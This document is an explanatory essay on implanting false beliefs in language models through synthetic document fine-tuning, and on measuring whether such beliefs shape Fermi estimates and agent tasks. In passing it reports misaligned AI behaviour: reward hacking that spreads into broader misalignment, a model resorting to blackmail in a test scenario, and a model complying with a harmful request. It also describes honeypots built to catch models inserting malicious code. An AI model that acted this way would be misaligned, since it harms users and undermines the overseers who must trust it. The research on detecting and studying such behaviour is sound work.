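# Do language models use implanted beliefs when nobody asks about them? Fermi estimates, open-ended writing and agent tasks

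## What is an implanted belief, and how can a model use it without being asked?

An implanted belief is a claim, usually a false one, that a language model treats as true because researchers trained it to. A common method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), in which researchers generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and similar texts written as if the claim were true, then train the model further on them. Afterwards the model usually repeats the claim when someone asks about it. It is less obvious whether the claim also affects the model's work on requests that don't mention it.

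The usual example is the oven temperature for baking a cake. Recipes normally call for about 350°F (177°C), but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents that give 450°F (232°C) as the professional standard. One way to check the result is to ask the model how hot the oven should be for a cake. Another is to ask it to write code for a smart oven and see which temperature the program uses.

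Asking for the temperature is a direct question because it asks about the subject by name. The smart-oven request tests indirect use, which means using the implanted claim to answer a request that neither states it nor asks about it. Although the request contains no sign that the number is in dispute, the model has to treat baking temperature as relevant to the code and use 450°F instead of the original claim, 350°F, which it learned from many recipes before the new claim was implanted.

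### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (April 2025), adapting document generators from two earlier safety studies. Slocum and colleagues use the same method with some changes.

They begin with a universe context, a several-paragraph description of a world in which the implanted claim is true. One of their claims is that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its universe context invents a discoverer (Dr. Elena Marconi, in 2018), an analysis of 14 million retail trades, a brain-imaging study and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions improved. The detail makes the claim easier to accept and settles questions that a single sentence would leave open. For example, the statement that gravity weakens with the cube of distance leaves open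 whether the Earth's year would change length or something else would hold it steady.

A universe context already includes some of the claim's implications, which makes it harder to test inference later. A model that mentions one of them may be recalling a document rather than inferring it.

A second language model turns the universe context into documents. It lists types of document that might contain the claim (academic papers, news articles, textbooks), then comes up with ideas for documents of each type, and then writes the documents in full. Wang and colleagues first break the universe context into a list of key facts and run these stages for each one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which adapts the same pipeline, used 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact and 40 ideas for each type. This produced 33,000 ideas, and the model wrote between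 one and ten documents from each. The stages are meant to make the documents varied, which matters a good deal for indirect use.

The last step is a single round of revision, in which the writing model criticizes and rewrites each document. Wang and colleagues at first reported a large benefit from this step. They later discovered that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision was correcting them. With the bug fixed, the benefit was modest. Slocum and colleagues still found one round worthwhile, but a second round had no effect or slightly weakened belief.

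The finished set contains 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or about 20 million tokens for one claim. Generating them with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, cost roughly $80.

Training on these documents alone makes the model bring up the implanted subject where it does not belong, a tendency that Slocum and colleagues call salience. If every training text is about cake, the model learns to write about cake whatever the context. To reduce salience, they mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They mask the tag, so the model reads it but is not trained to produce it. The model can then associate writing about cake with the tag, which no user will ever type, and still learn the content of the documents. These remedies work well, but the final models still mention the subject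 somewhat more often than the original model did before any implanting. Salience matters for indirect use because a model that talks about oven temperatures in every context will also do so in a researcher's tests.

In most experiments, Slocum and colleagues train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters and openly available weights. The model learns to predict the next token of each document, as it did when it was first trained on web text. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of adjusting all the weights. For a weight matrix W, LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the trained model computes with W + BA. They set the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, to 64, while W has thousands of rows and columns.

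Most experiments implant one claim per model, and the training texts are documents, not conversations. A user's request for smart-oven code therefore looks quite unlike anything in the fine-tuning data.

### From plausible claims to absurd ones

Some claims are much harder to implant than others, because the original model has more reason to reject them. Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 claims into four plausibility categories. Two of these depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data end.

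| Category | Claims | Example | What stands against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks with it | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In June 2022 the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf | Some reports in the training data |
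| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped the April 2025 "Liberation Day" tariffs within days | Nothing in the training data |

The sorting is rough, as Slocum and colleagues acknowledge. The egregious group includes the claim that cakes need a hot oven, alongside the claims that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places and that Western intelligence agencies made up the Berlin Wall. The full cake claim is odder than the hot oven alone, since it also calls for frozen butter and a quarter cup each of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. A finer measure of plausibility is the probability that the original model assigns to the false option in a multiple-choice question. This predicted the success of the training fairly well, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests. Asking the original model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked less well.

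For the claims about events after the cutoff, the researchers picked real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and implanted versions in which they never happened. The model often rates those versions as more likely even before the training, so a high score in this category is weaker evidence that the training did anything.

### What "belief" means here

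Wang and colleagues loosely define belief in a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide ..." They add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) likewise say in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues trace the approach to philosophers including Daniel Dennett, who held, roughly, that a system has a belief if assuming it does is a good way to predict its behavior.

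Indirect use is central to this definition, which depends mostly on the phrase "a wide range of contexts". Direct questions, however many, cover little more than one context. A model that had learned only to produce "450°F" when a question mentions both cake and temperature would pass all of them and still write 350 into the smart-oven program.

The definition also treats belief as a matter of degree, because real models are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the cubic law of gravity, and the model then used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of the cubic law and the real law and asked which was more likely to be true, it picked the real one. If a person did this, we would suspect pretence or confusion. Under the behavioral definition, we do not have to decide which, and the model believes the cubic law in some contexts but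 not in others.

A harder problem is that a model can pass a broad set of behavioral tests and still not change in the way a believer would. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model in training earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by quitting a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in other ways too, but this doesn't happen if the prompt during training describes the hacking as acceptable. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from SDF, using about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as helpful to developers who want to find flaws. The trained model endorsed the idea when asked, applied it in related tasks and held to it under challenge. But when they then let it learn to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents,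 scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs against 0.25 to 0.36.

That study implanted an idea closer to an attitude than to a fact about ovens, and SDF did steer later learning predictably when it created a new association instead of overriding an old one. So the result does not carry over directly to claims like the one about cake. But it does mean that a model's consistent behavior now does not reliably predict how it will respond to further training.

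### Why researchers implant beliefs

Most of the reasons come from AI safety research, and nearly all of them depend on the model using the claim unprompted.

One reason to implant beliefs is to build test models with known properties, often called model organisms. Researchers need these to test whether an auditing method can find hidden behavior. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors that it does not disclose when asked. They trained some of the models on synthetic documents, and these were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behavior. This fits a warning from Slocum and colleagues that leftover salience can make such exercises artificially easy.

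A second purpose is to replace hazardous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, so that someone who gets past a model's refusals receives instructions that do not work. Wang and colleagues tried this on four topics, including how to make ricin and methamphetamine. When they used a very long prompt to get past the trained model's refusals, it almost always gave the false version. At larger scale, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on synthetic misinformation about biological threats but found no substantial drop in their scores on proxy tests of such knowledge. The scores often rose for models whose original training data they had already filtered. They suspect that the documents, though wrong, made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests. The two studies measured different things, and neither settles whether the approach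 could work across a whole field of knowledge.

The most recent reason to implant beliefs is to evaluate alignment. Models can notice that they are being tested, and might behave well during the test and badly afterwards. Sutradhar and Roger explain that one way around this is to make the model believe something false about its situation, for example that no evaluation is taking place. A false belief can also serve as a honeypot, which leads a misaligned model to reveal itself. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. A model trying to insert malicious code then has a reason to add that comment, which is easy to search for. In these cases nobody plans to ask the model about the claim, so the belief is useful only if it affects what the model does without being asked.

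SDF is also used for more than implanting falsehoods. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes using it to align Anthropic's Claude models by training them on documents about the constitution that sets out Claude's intended character and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of such texts cut the rate at which a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The texts did not have to be about blackmail for this to happen, so here too the training was useful because the model applied the material in other situations.

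Wang and colleagues urge caution about using SDF outside research. Current models often express discomfort about being taught falsehoods, and models that come to expect this may stop trusting what people tell them. They recommend that developers who use SDF on a widely deployed model tell the model so, even if they don't name the claims.

### Generality, robustness and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth, or how closely a model treats an implanted claim like something it learned in its original training. They break it into three properties. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in relevant tasks and reasoning, even when they are only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and counterargument, such as in a debate with a second model that attacks it. Internal representation is whether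 the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, look the same for the implanted claim as for statements it learned to be true.

This report is about generality, meaning whether a model uses a belief when nobody asks about it. A model could defend 450°F through a long debate but never use that temperature when a task involves setting an oven. A model also often uses a claim placed in its prompt, then abandons it at the first serious challenge.

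To measure generality, Slocum and colleagues use three kinds of request and have another language model judge whether each response fits the implanted claim or the original one. In downstream task tests, the model does a practical job, such as writing the smart-oven code or a web page with a sample baking recipe. In causal implications tests, it answers a question about a consequence of the claim that doesn't mention the claim itself, such as what temperature-related safety rules a commercial bakery should follow. Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from a series of simpler guesses, involve the longest chain of reasoning. In their example, the model estimates a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which the baking temperature can affect only through how hot the ovens run and how soon they wear out.

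## How is indirect use tested and scored?

A test of indirect use needs a request that doesn't mention the claim and a rule for deciding whether the response relied on it. Slocum and colleagues wrote separate requests and scoring rules for each of their three tests. They plot the results side by side, but the rules differ enough that the same set of responses could score 80% under one rule and 30% under another.

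### What the three tests ask

A downstream task, such as the smart-oven program, comes with a list of tools and some realistic requirements. The model has to choose a temperature, which appears as a number in the code. In Slocum and colleagues' published transcripts, the tools are only names in the prompt. The model replies with a single message containing a plan and some code, and the judge reads that message.

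The causal implications question about bakery safety rules is more open-ended. Hotter ovens cause worse burns, so the rules should be stricter if cakes bake at 450°F. But a model can give sensible advice, such as wearing thick gloves and keeping the floor dry, without showing which temperature it assumes.

Fermi estimates are even less directly related to the claim. To use it in the maintenance budget, the model would have to reason that hotter ovens need more frequent repairs, then estimate the yearly cost. It could also reasonably multiply the number of ovens by the price of a typical service contract, without considering temperature.

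We should expect more responses to mention neither version of the facts as requests become less direct. The score depends heavily on how the judge treats these responses.

### What the judge does with silence

Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judges the responses in all three tests. It receives the request, the tested model's response and two detailed descriptions, one of a world where the implanted claim is true and one of a world where the original claim is true. The descriptions are neutrally labeled "Phenomenon 1" and "Phenomenon 2". The judge reasons about the response before giving its verdict, and the rules for the verdict differ between tests.

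| | Downstream tasks | Causal implications | Fermi estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judge know which version is false? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What counts as the implanted claim | Specific, accurate details that the task did not supply | Details found only in the false version, treated as real | The particular false figures, methods or facts, treated as real |
| What counts as the original claim | Specific, accurate details that the task did not supply | Details found only in the true version, or a response that is consistent with it and leaves out the false one | Details found only in the true version, such as 350°F |
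| Response mentions neither version | Ambiguous | Original claim | Ambiguous |

Under the downstream rules, the judge must apply the same standard to both versions and choose "ambiguous" when in doubt. Generic advice and technical frameworks don't count for either version.

The causal rules favor the original claim. The judge needs specific evidence to choose the implanted claim, but chooses the original by default if the response is consistent with it and never mentions the false one. The guidelines explain that a model that hasn't learned about a surprising false event typically won't mention it. This makes sense for a question about the fall of a government, but less sense for bakery safety, where a model that firmly believes the 450°F claim may also have no reason to mention it. The guidelines allow "ambiguous" for responses that could truly reflect either version, but the final-answer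 template lists only the two phenomena, so the judge may use "ambiguous" even less than the guidelines permit.

Under the Fermi rules, silence is not enough for a response to count as the original claim. It has to state something like 350°F, butter at room temperature or one to two teaspoons of vanilla. A response that discusses how much energy commercial ovens use but gives no temperature is scored as ambiguous. The instructions call this rule an "important change", which suggests that the researchers began with something like the causal rule and then revised it.

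The Fermi judge does not check the estimate itself. Slocum and colleagues' summary describes the measure as the share of responses in which the estimate and its reasoning fit the implanted claim better than the original one. But the judge has no reference figure for a bakery's maintenance budget under either claim, and its instructions exclude answers that only lean toward the false one. If a trained model raises its budget by a fifth because it assumes hotter ovens, but never writes that assumption down, the judge should rate the response ambiguous. A model that mentions the 450°F standard in passing and then takes its budget from somewhere else could count as using the claim. The score therefore measures whether the claim appears in the written reasoning, which gives a model with high salience an advantage.

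Claims with several parts, such as the full cake claim, are also hard to score, because a recipe might take its oven temperature from one world and its butter from the other. For downstream tasks and Fermi estimates, the judge should score the response by its most important parts and ignore confusion in the rest, but it has to decide which parts are most important.

### From labels to a rate

Slocum and colleagues skip the ambiguous responses. If F is the number of responses that fit the implanted claim and T is the number that fit the original one, the implanted belief rate is

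rate = F / (F + T)

In an invented example, a model gives 40 responses to questions about bakeries, of which 12 name the implanted claim, 3 name the original claim and 25 name neither. If the judge marks the 25 as ambiguous, the rate excludes them and is 12 / (12 + 3) = 80%. If the judge instead counts them toward the original claim, that claim's total rises from 3 to 28, and the same responses give a rate of 12 / (12 + 28) = 30%.

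Rates from different tests therefore cannot be compared directly. If a model scored 80% on Fermi estimates and 30% on causal implications, the difference could come entirely from the scoring, so it would not by itself show that the belief affects the model's arithmetic more than its advice.

The rate without silent responses measures which version the model uses when one of them comes up, which is what matters for a smart oven, whose program must contain some temperature. The rate with silent responses included measures how often the implanted claim comes up at all. This matters more to a researcher who has implanted a belief as a trap and needs the model to act on it. Neither rate captures a belief that changes an answer without appearing in it. In the invented example, the model may have assumed the implanted claim in anywhere from none to all of the 25 silent responses, so the true share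 of responses that relied on it could be anywhere from 30% (12 of 40) to 92.5% (37 of 40).

Dropping responses also makes the rate noisier. In the example, the 80% comes from 15 responses. If they are independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 15), or about 10 percentage points. The error bars that Slocum and colleagues plot instead show the standard deviation across claims. Most plausibility categories have five claims, so one outlier can shift a category's average considerably.

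Even within one test, two models' scores can be based on different shares of their responses. When Slocum and colleagues asked directly about events after the knowledge cutoff, the original model declined to answer 50% of the time and the trained model 20% of the time. They calculated each model's score from its remaining answers.

Sutradhar and Roger avoid this problem. They ask each model the same questions about the same 25 claims (eight downstream tasks, six causal questions and eight Fermi estimates per claim) and divide the number of responses that show belief by the number of claim and question pairs, so an ambiguous response counts against belief. Under this rule, the invented model scores 30% on every test. They also use a single judge prompt throughout, which does not reveal which version is false. These choices make their rates easier to compare with one another, but the rates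 are not comparable with those of Slocum and colleagues, even where the tests have the same names.

Sutradhar and Roger put the claim in the model's prompt, so they also fail any response that cites the prompt as its source, even if it follows the claim. They checked a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, which is worthwhile because the judge seems to have got one of their published transcripts wrong. The claim was that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the model's reasoning gives the date "as per the given account", but the judge passed the response as not citing its source. The question included the words "based on this account", which may explain the mistake.

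### Hints in the wording of a task

A request that tests indirect use has to touch on the subject of the claim, or the claim would be irrelevant. Whoever writes the request can easily go further and give away part of the claim, as that question does.

One downstream task from Slocum and colleagues tests whether a model uses the implanted claim that traders are drawn to Fibonacci ratios. It asks the model to improve a trading algorithm, mentions that retail traders seem to "cluster orders around certain percentage-based retracement levels", and asks whether modeling this behavior would help. The prompt therefore contains most of the claim, without the word "Fibonacci". Fibonacci retracement levels are also a standard tool of chart analysis, so a model could bring them up without any special training. One model did bring them up after the researchers had tried to edit the claim directly into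 its weights, but they present its response as an example of not using the claim.

Some hints are subtler. One Fermi question for the same claim is about university programs that combine psychology with quantitative finance and the demand that has driven their creation "since 2018", the year of the invented discovery.

Slocum and colleagues address this problem in their instructions to the downstream judge. The judge must decide whether the model shows knowledge of its own or is only going along with what the task assumes. It then applies what they call an independence test, checking whether someone who knew nothing about the actual phenomena could have produced the same response. A plan that merely repeats the point about clustered orders fails this test, but one that cites Dr. Marconi's 2018 research passes, because the request mentions neither the name nor the study. Similarly, the Fermi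 rules do not count working with a question's premise or terminology as belief.

The independence test accounts for content that the model copies from the request, but not for the request reminding the model of the subject. A request that mentions clustered orders gives a trained model a strong cue to recall its training documents on that subject, and everything it then adds from them will look independent. A real trading desk might give no such cue. The test also works best for details that nobody could guess, such as invented names and statistics, so a model can pass more easily by reciting its training documents than by applying the general idea in its own words.

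Some of the requests in Sutradhar and Roger's tests are more direct. One claim is that a made-up "Wicksell-Haberler Theorem" requires central banks to raise interest rates during deflation. The downstream task names the theorem and asks for talking points on how it should guide rate decisions when prices are falling. Another claim makes New York City the capital of Canada and places it in the Himalayas, and the Fermi question asks roughly how many meters above sea level Canada's capital sits. Answering that takes one inference from the claim, whereas estimating the bakery's maintenance budget takes several. Both are called Fermi estimates, so high scores on different sets of questions can mean quite different things.

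### Why the original model takes the same tests

Because of these hints, a trained model's rate is hard to interpret without the original model's rate on the same requests. If the trained model's responses fit the implanted claim 80% of the time and the original model's do so 5% of the time, the training probably explains the difference. If the original model's rate is already 70%, something other than the training accounts for most of the 80%.

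Hints in the questions are one such explanation. In *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, James Lucassen gives an example from the earlier study by Wang and colleagues. One test used multiple-choice questions that offered the implanted claim as an option but left out the true answer. Random guessing would score 25%, but on egregious claims the original model picked the implanted answer about 50% of the time, because the context or phrasing of a question sometimes gave it away.

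The original model may also have assigned the implanted claim a high probability before the claim was implanted, which is a particular problem for events after the knowledge cutoff. If the judge too readily marks vague responses as using the implanted claim, it will do the same for the original model, so comparing the two models' scores will reveal at least part of the bias.

The baseline depends on the counting rule too. In one check, Sutradhar and Roger put false claims in the prompt of a model that had not been trained on them. The model followed the claim in 30% of its responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The 8% is the baseline for testing whether a trained model treats the claim as its own knowledge, since a model that says where it got a claim may simply be following instructions.

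### Can the tests tell belief from pretence?

Even with a good baseline, we can establish only that the training changed the model's behavior, not whether the model now believes the claim or is playing the part of a model that does. This limit is Lucassen's main objection to the existing metrics.

Lucassen repeated part of Wang and colleagues' work with a new false claim, that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. The sugar actually helps preserve it. He trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct three times over on 10,000 synthetic documents and used four tests from the earlier study. Two were multiple-choice, one used open-ended questions, and one showed the model the true and false versions of the claim and asked it to work out which was true. The trained model scored between 48% and 78%, roughly in line with the original results for egregious claims.

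Lucassen then tried to get the same scores without any training. Stating the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation, did poorly on every test but one. Adding ten examples of a model answering in line with blatant falsehoods, such as that the Pacific Ocean is smaller than Lake Superior, beat the trained model on all four. Lucassen suspected that the examples worked as an instruction to pretend, so he explicitly told the model to pretend that the false claim was true and to answer all questions accordingly. It scored 100% on all four tests, and still scored nearly 100% when he added a warning that it had just been fine-tuned on something false.

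All four tests ask about the claim directly, so the experiment does not measure indirect use. But the objection still applies to indirect use, because an instruction to answer every question as if the claim were true covers a request for smart-oven code as well as a question about cake. The rules for the three indirect tests provide no way to detect a model that pretends consistently.

Lucassen argues that these tests can mislead researchers who use them to develop better ways of implanting beliefs. They could select a method that works by teaching the model to play along, and they could not tell this from the scores. He accepts that any test can be fooled on purpose, and that this is not much of a flaw when measuring what an ordinary model believes when asked a straight question. Modern pregnancy tests, for example, are very accurate even though adding hormones to the sample can produce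 a positive result. I think he is right, and his concern applies most to methods that train directly against the judge.

Lucassen proposes testing the belief where acting on it would do harm. Models learn in training to avoid harming people, so a model that is only pretending should drop the pretence when someone might get hurt. He trained a model on documents claiming that bleach is an effective sports drink, then asked it questions from users who clearly planned to drink some. Lucassen reports that the highest-scoring method, instructing the model to pretend, reached only 20%. His main guess is that he trained the model too little for such an extreme claim. A reader with experience of SDF agreed that the model had not learned the claim well, and suspected that some of the documents contradicted it. The reader suggested implanting a claim that is harmless by itself but dangerous in combination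 with something else, such as that uranium is lighter than air, and then asking whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard.

Slocum and colleagues ran similar comparisons with more success. They too found that a model told to pretend does well on direct questions, but its score fell sharply when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. A similar warning made almost no difference in Lucassen's experiment. The two setups used different claims and wording, and Slocum and colleagues supplied a full universe context where Lucassen supplied a sentence. For subtle claims and for events before the cutoff, the pretending model also followed the implanted claim much less often than the SDF model did in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. These results are decent evidence that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend, at least for claims that are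 not absurd.

However, harm is not a reliable filter. Lucassen gave DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, a long prompt written for Claude in an earlier safety experiment. R1 complied with a harmful request, and it still complied when he added a tag marking the scenario as fiction, even though it noted in its reasoning that the setting was fictional.

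## Do implanted beliefs change numerical estimates?

A false claim can change a Fermi estimate only by changing one of its guesses or how the model combines them. In the bakery example from Slocum and colleagues, the claim about baking temperature can change the estimated maintenance budget only by changing the model's guess about wear on the ovens.

A made-up example illustrates how large the effect might be. Suppose a large bakery has 20 ovens. Each costs $10,000, lasts ten years and needs $1,000 of repairs a year, so an oven costs $2,000 a year and all 20 cost $40,000. Mixers, refrigerators and other equipment add $60,000, for a total annual budget of $100,000. A model that assumes baking at 450°F might estimate that an oven lasts only eight years and needs $1,250 of repairs a year. Each oven then costs $2,500 a year, which brings the total for ovens to $50,000 and the budget to $110,000.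 Spending on ovens rises by 25%, but the budget rises by only 10%, because ovens made up 40% of the original budget (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1).

The claim implies that the budget should be higher, but it doesn't specify eight years or $1,250. The size of the increase depends on further guesses about what an extra 100°F does to an oven.

A 10% difference is also very small for a Fermi estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives small models Fermi problems with a prompt to answer within an order of magnitude, and the prompt describes a dropped or extra factor of 10 as the most common failure. So even if a model reasoned correctly from the implanted claim at every step, we couldn't tell from its answer.

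### What Slocum and colleagues found

Slocum and colleagues gave the Fermi questions to four versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct: the original model, the SDF model, a model with a system prompt written to convince it of the claim, and a model whose weights they had edited directly. The SDF model and the prompted model both used the claim when estimating quantities several steps removed from it, but the weight-edited model largely failed to do so.

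They plot the rates for each plausibility category without printing the values, and they say little about how the categories differ on this test. They do note that the original model already scored high on events after the knowledge cutoff, so the trained model's scores in that category are the least informative. On downstream tasks, they report generally high rates except for egregious claims, but they don't separately discuss egregious claims in Fermi estimates. I expect these claims to do worse there too, since the original model's opinion of a claim predicted success on most of the other tests.

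At least one egregious claim affected estimates on a distant topic. Slocum and colleagues report that implanted beliefs about the law of gravity affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets, which are planets orbiting other stars. They describe this as a belief generalizing "quite far".

It is hard to say what the estimate should have been, though. If gravity weakens with the cube of distance, planets have no stable orbits. The slightest disturbance makes a planet spiral into its star or drift away, so a model that worked out the physics fully should put the number of exoplanets near zero. A model that only replaced the formula for orbital periods would change its estimate much less. Under the real law, a planet twice as far from its star takes about 2.8 times as long to go around, and under the cubic law it takes 4 times as long. Distant planets would then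 pass in front of their stars less often, and astronomers would find somewhat fewer of them. The universe context could also describe a mechanism that keeps orbits stable, in which case perhaps the estimate shouldn't change.

Slocum and colleagues do not say which way the estimates moved, or how far. They refer readers to an appendix for transcripts, but those are all about another claim, the one about traders and Fibonacci ratios.

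### Fibonacci ratios and tuition revenue

In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...), each number is the sum of the two before it. Further along the sequence, each number is about 61.8% of the next number, 38.2% of the number two places later, and 23.6% of the number three places later. Some traders who study price charts use these percentages. If a stock rises from $100 to $200 and then starts to fall, they think the fall might stop at $161.80, where the stock would have lost 38.2% of its gain.

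The implanted claim is that traders unknowingly favor these prices. According to the universe context, the human brain naturally prefers proportions based on the golden ratio, about 1.618, so people placing orders in a hurry choose prices that "feel right" and match Fibonacci levels. The effect, named Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, supposedly gets stronger when markets are uncertain. Slocum and colleagues classify the claim as subtle.

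In the published Fermi question, the model has to estimate the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programs that combine behavioral psychology with quantitative finance at major universities in the northeastern United States. It has to break the estimate down into the number of programs, average enrollment, tuition rate and the "market demand factors" behind new programs. If the claim were true, trading firms would have more reason to hire people trained in both subjects, and universities would have more reason to offer such programs. Revenue should therefore be higher than in the real world, although nothing in the claim indicates how much higher.

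Slocum and colleagues publish one answer each from the SDF model, the prompted model and the weight-edited model.

| | SDF model | Prompted model | Weight-edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the implanted claim | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programs | 14 | 23 | 17 |
| Students per program | 68 | 20 | 25 |
| Yearly tuition per student | $64,350 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Product of the three | $61.3 million | $23.0 million | $23.4 million |
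| Final answer | $66.0 million | $23.0 million | $23.4 million |

The prompted and weight-edited models multiply correctly, but the SDF model makes two small mistakes. It calculates 14 × 68 = 952 students, then multiplies by $64,350 and gets $61,281,200 instead of $61,261,200. It multiplies that result by 0.87, on the grounds that 87% of students complete their program, and gets $53,304,564 instead of $53,314,644. It then adds $12.7 million to get $66,004,564. Without the mistakes, the total would be $65,997,244, which also rounds to $66 million.

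The model's choice of what to include affects the estimate far more than these slips. The question asked only for tuition, but the model included the $12.7 million in income from research partnerships. Adjusting for the completion rate is doubtful too, because students who drop out have still paid for the time they were enrolled. Leaving out both adjustments gives $61.3 million, and leaving out only the partnerships gives $53.3 million. Both figures are still more than twice what the other two models estimated.

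### Did the Fibonacci claim raise the estimate?

The SDF model's answer emphasizes Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring, but the model's belief in the theory may not be why its estimate is so high. Before giving any numbers, the model explains the growth in these programs by citing the invented brain-imaging research, the theory's use by high-frequency trading firms and the hedge fund whose predictions improved by 23%.

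The three guesses don't fit this explanation very well. The SDF model's estimate uses 0.82 times as many programs as the weight-edited model's, 2.72 times as many students per program and 1.17 times the tuition, so its product is 2.6 times as large. Enrollment accounts for nearly all of the difference. But the SDF model's answer cites the Fibonacci research as a reason for universities to create programs, and its estimate uses the fewest programs of the three models. The answer gives no reason for the figure of 68 students per program.

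The enrollment estimates may differ partly because the models counted different things. In the SDF model's estimate, a program lasts two years, so 68 students could mean 34 in each year's class. The prompted model's estimate uses "20 students per program per year", which could count everyone enrolled or only new students. If it counts only new students in two-year programs, the total should have been $46 million instead of $23 million. A difference in definitions could therefore account for a factor of two, even if the implanted belief about Fibonacci had no effect.

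The prompted model mentions Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring when explaining why so many universities would have started or expanded these programs, but its total is within 2% of the total from the weight-edited model, which never mentions the idea. A reader who saw only the totals would have no reason to think that only one model had used the claim.

The claim may still have affected the prompted model's arithmetic. The model connects the claim with its guess for the number of programs, and that guess, 23, is the highest of any model. But it also assumes fewer students and lower tuition than the weight-edited model, and these differences happen to cancel out the extra programs. Perhaps the claim raised its guess for programs and the other guesses came out low by chance.

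We can't tell from one answer per model. Suppose repeated answers from the same model typically vary by a factor of two in either direction (more exactly, that their natural logarithms follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ln 2). Two answers from that model would then differ by a factor of 2.9 or more, the gap between $66 million and $23 million, over a quarter of the time. The real spread could be smaller or larger, and we can only find out by asking the question many times. The published set also has no answer from the original model, which is the natural comparison for all three.

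### Citing a claim and shifting a number

The SDF model's $66 million and the prompted model's $23 million should count as using the claim under the Fermi judge's rules, because both answers are based on Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring being real. The weight-edited model's answer contains no details from either version of the facts, so it should count as ambiguous.

A high implanted belief rate on Fermi estimates is therefore good evidence that the claim enters the model's reasoning. The tuition question never mentions Fibonacci, so a model that had only memorized answers to direct questions would probably not mention him. But the rate doesn't measure whether the claim changes the estimate.

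The wording of the tuition question makes it especially easy for the model to cite the claim without using it. The model has to discuss market demand, but demand is not one of the numbers it multiplies. It can cite Fibonacci research when discussing demand, then guess the same enrollment and tuition it would have guessed anyway.

Some questions can't separate the two at all. Sutradhar and Roger put claims in the prompt of a specially trained model. One claim is that a space telescope has discovered an Earth-like planet with oceans orbiting Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. Their Fermi question is how long a probe traveling at 20% of the speed of light would take to get there. The model treats the planet as real, divides 4.25 light-years by 0.2 and answers 21.25 years, and the judge counts this as belief. But the trip to the star would take 21.25 years whether or not it has such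 a planet.

At the other extreme, the claim can supply one of the numbers in the calculation. Another implanted claim is that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old Apple is, a model that takes the year to be 2023 answers 28, whereas the real founding year of 1976 would give 47. The claim obviously changes the answer, but the question is almost direct and takes only one subtraction. The bakery budget and the tuition question are more interesting because the claim should affect the number through several steps, though those steps also make it much harder to tell whether it did.

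### How to measure the shift

A better test would ask the original model and the trained model for the same estimate many times and compare the difference between them with the difference that the claim implies. It makes sense to compare logarithms, because errors in a Fermi estimate multiply. An answer twice too high and an answer twice too low then cancel out. If E is an estimate, the calculation is

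observed shift = average of ln E (trained model) − average of ln E (original model)

share of the implied shift = observed shift / implied shift

A share near 1 would mean that the model fully applies the claim when making its estimate, and a share near 0 would mean that the claim does not affect the estimate, however often the model mentions it. Errors that both models make on a question, such as overestimating the number of bakeries, would mostly cancel out in the comparison.

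The choice of question strongly affects how many answers researchers need. If answers vary by a factor of two as before, they would need about 830 from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the 10% rise in the bakery's budget at the 5% significance level, but only about seven to detect a tripling.

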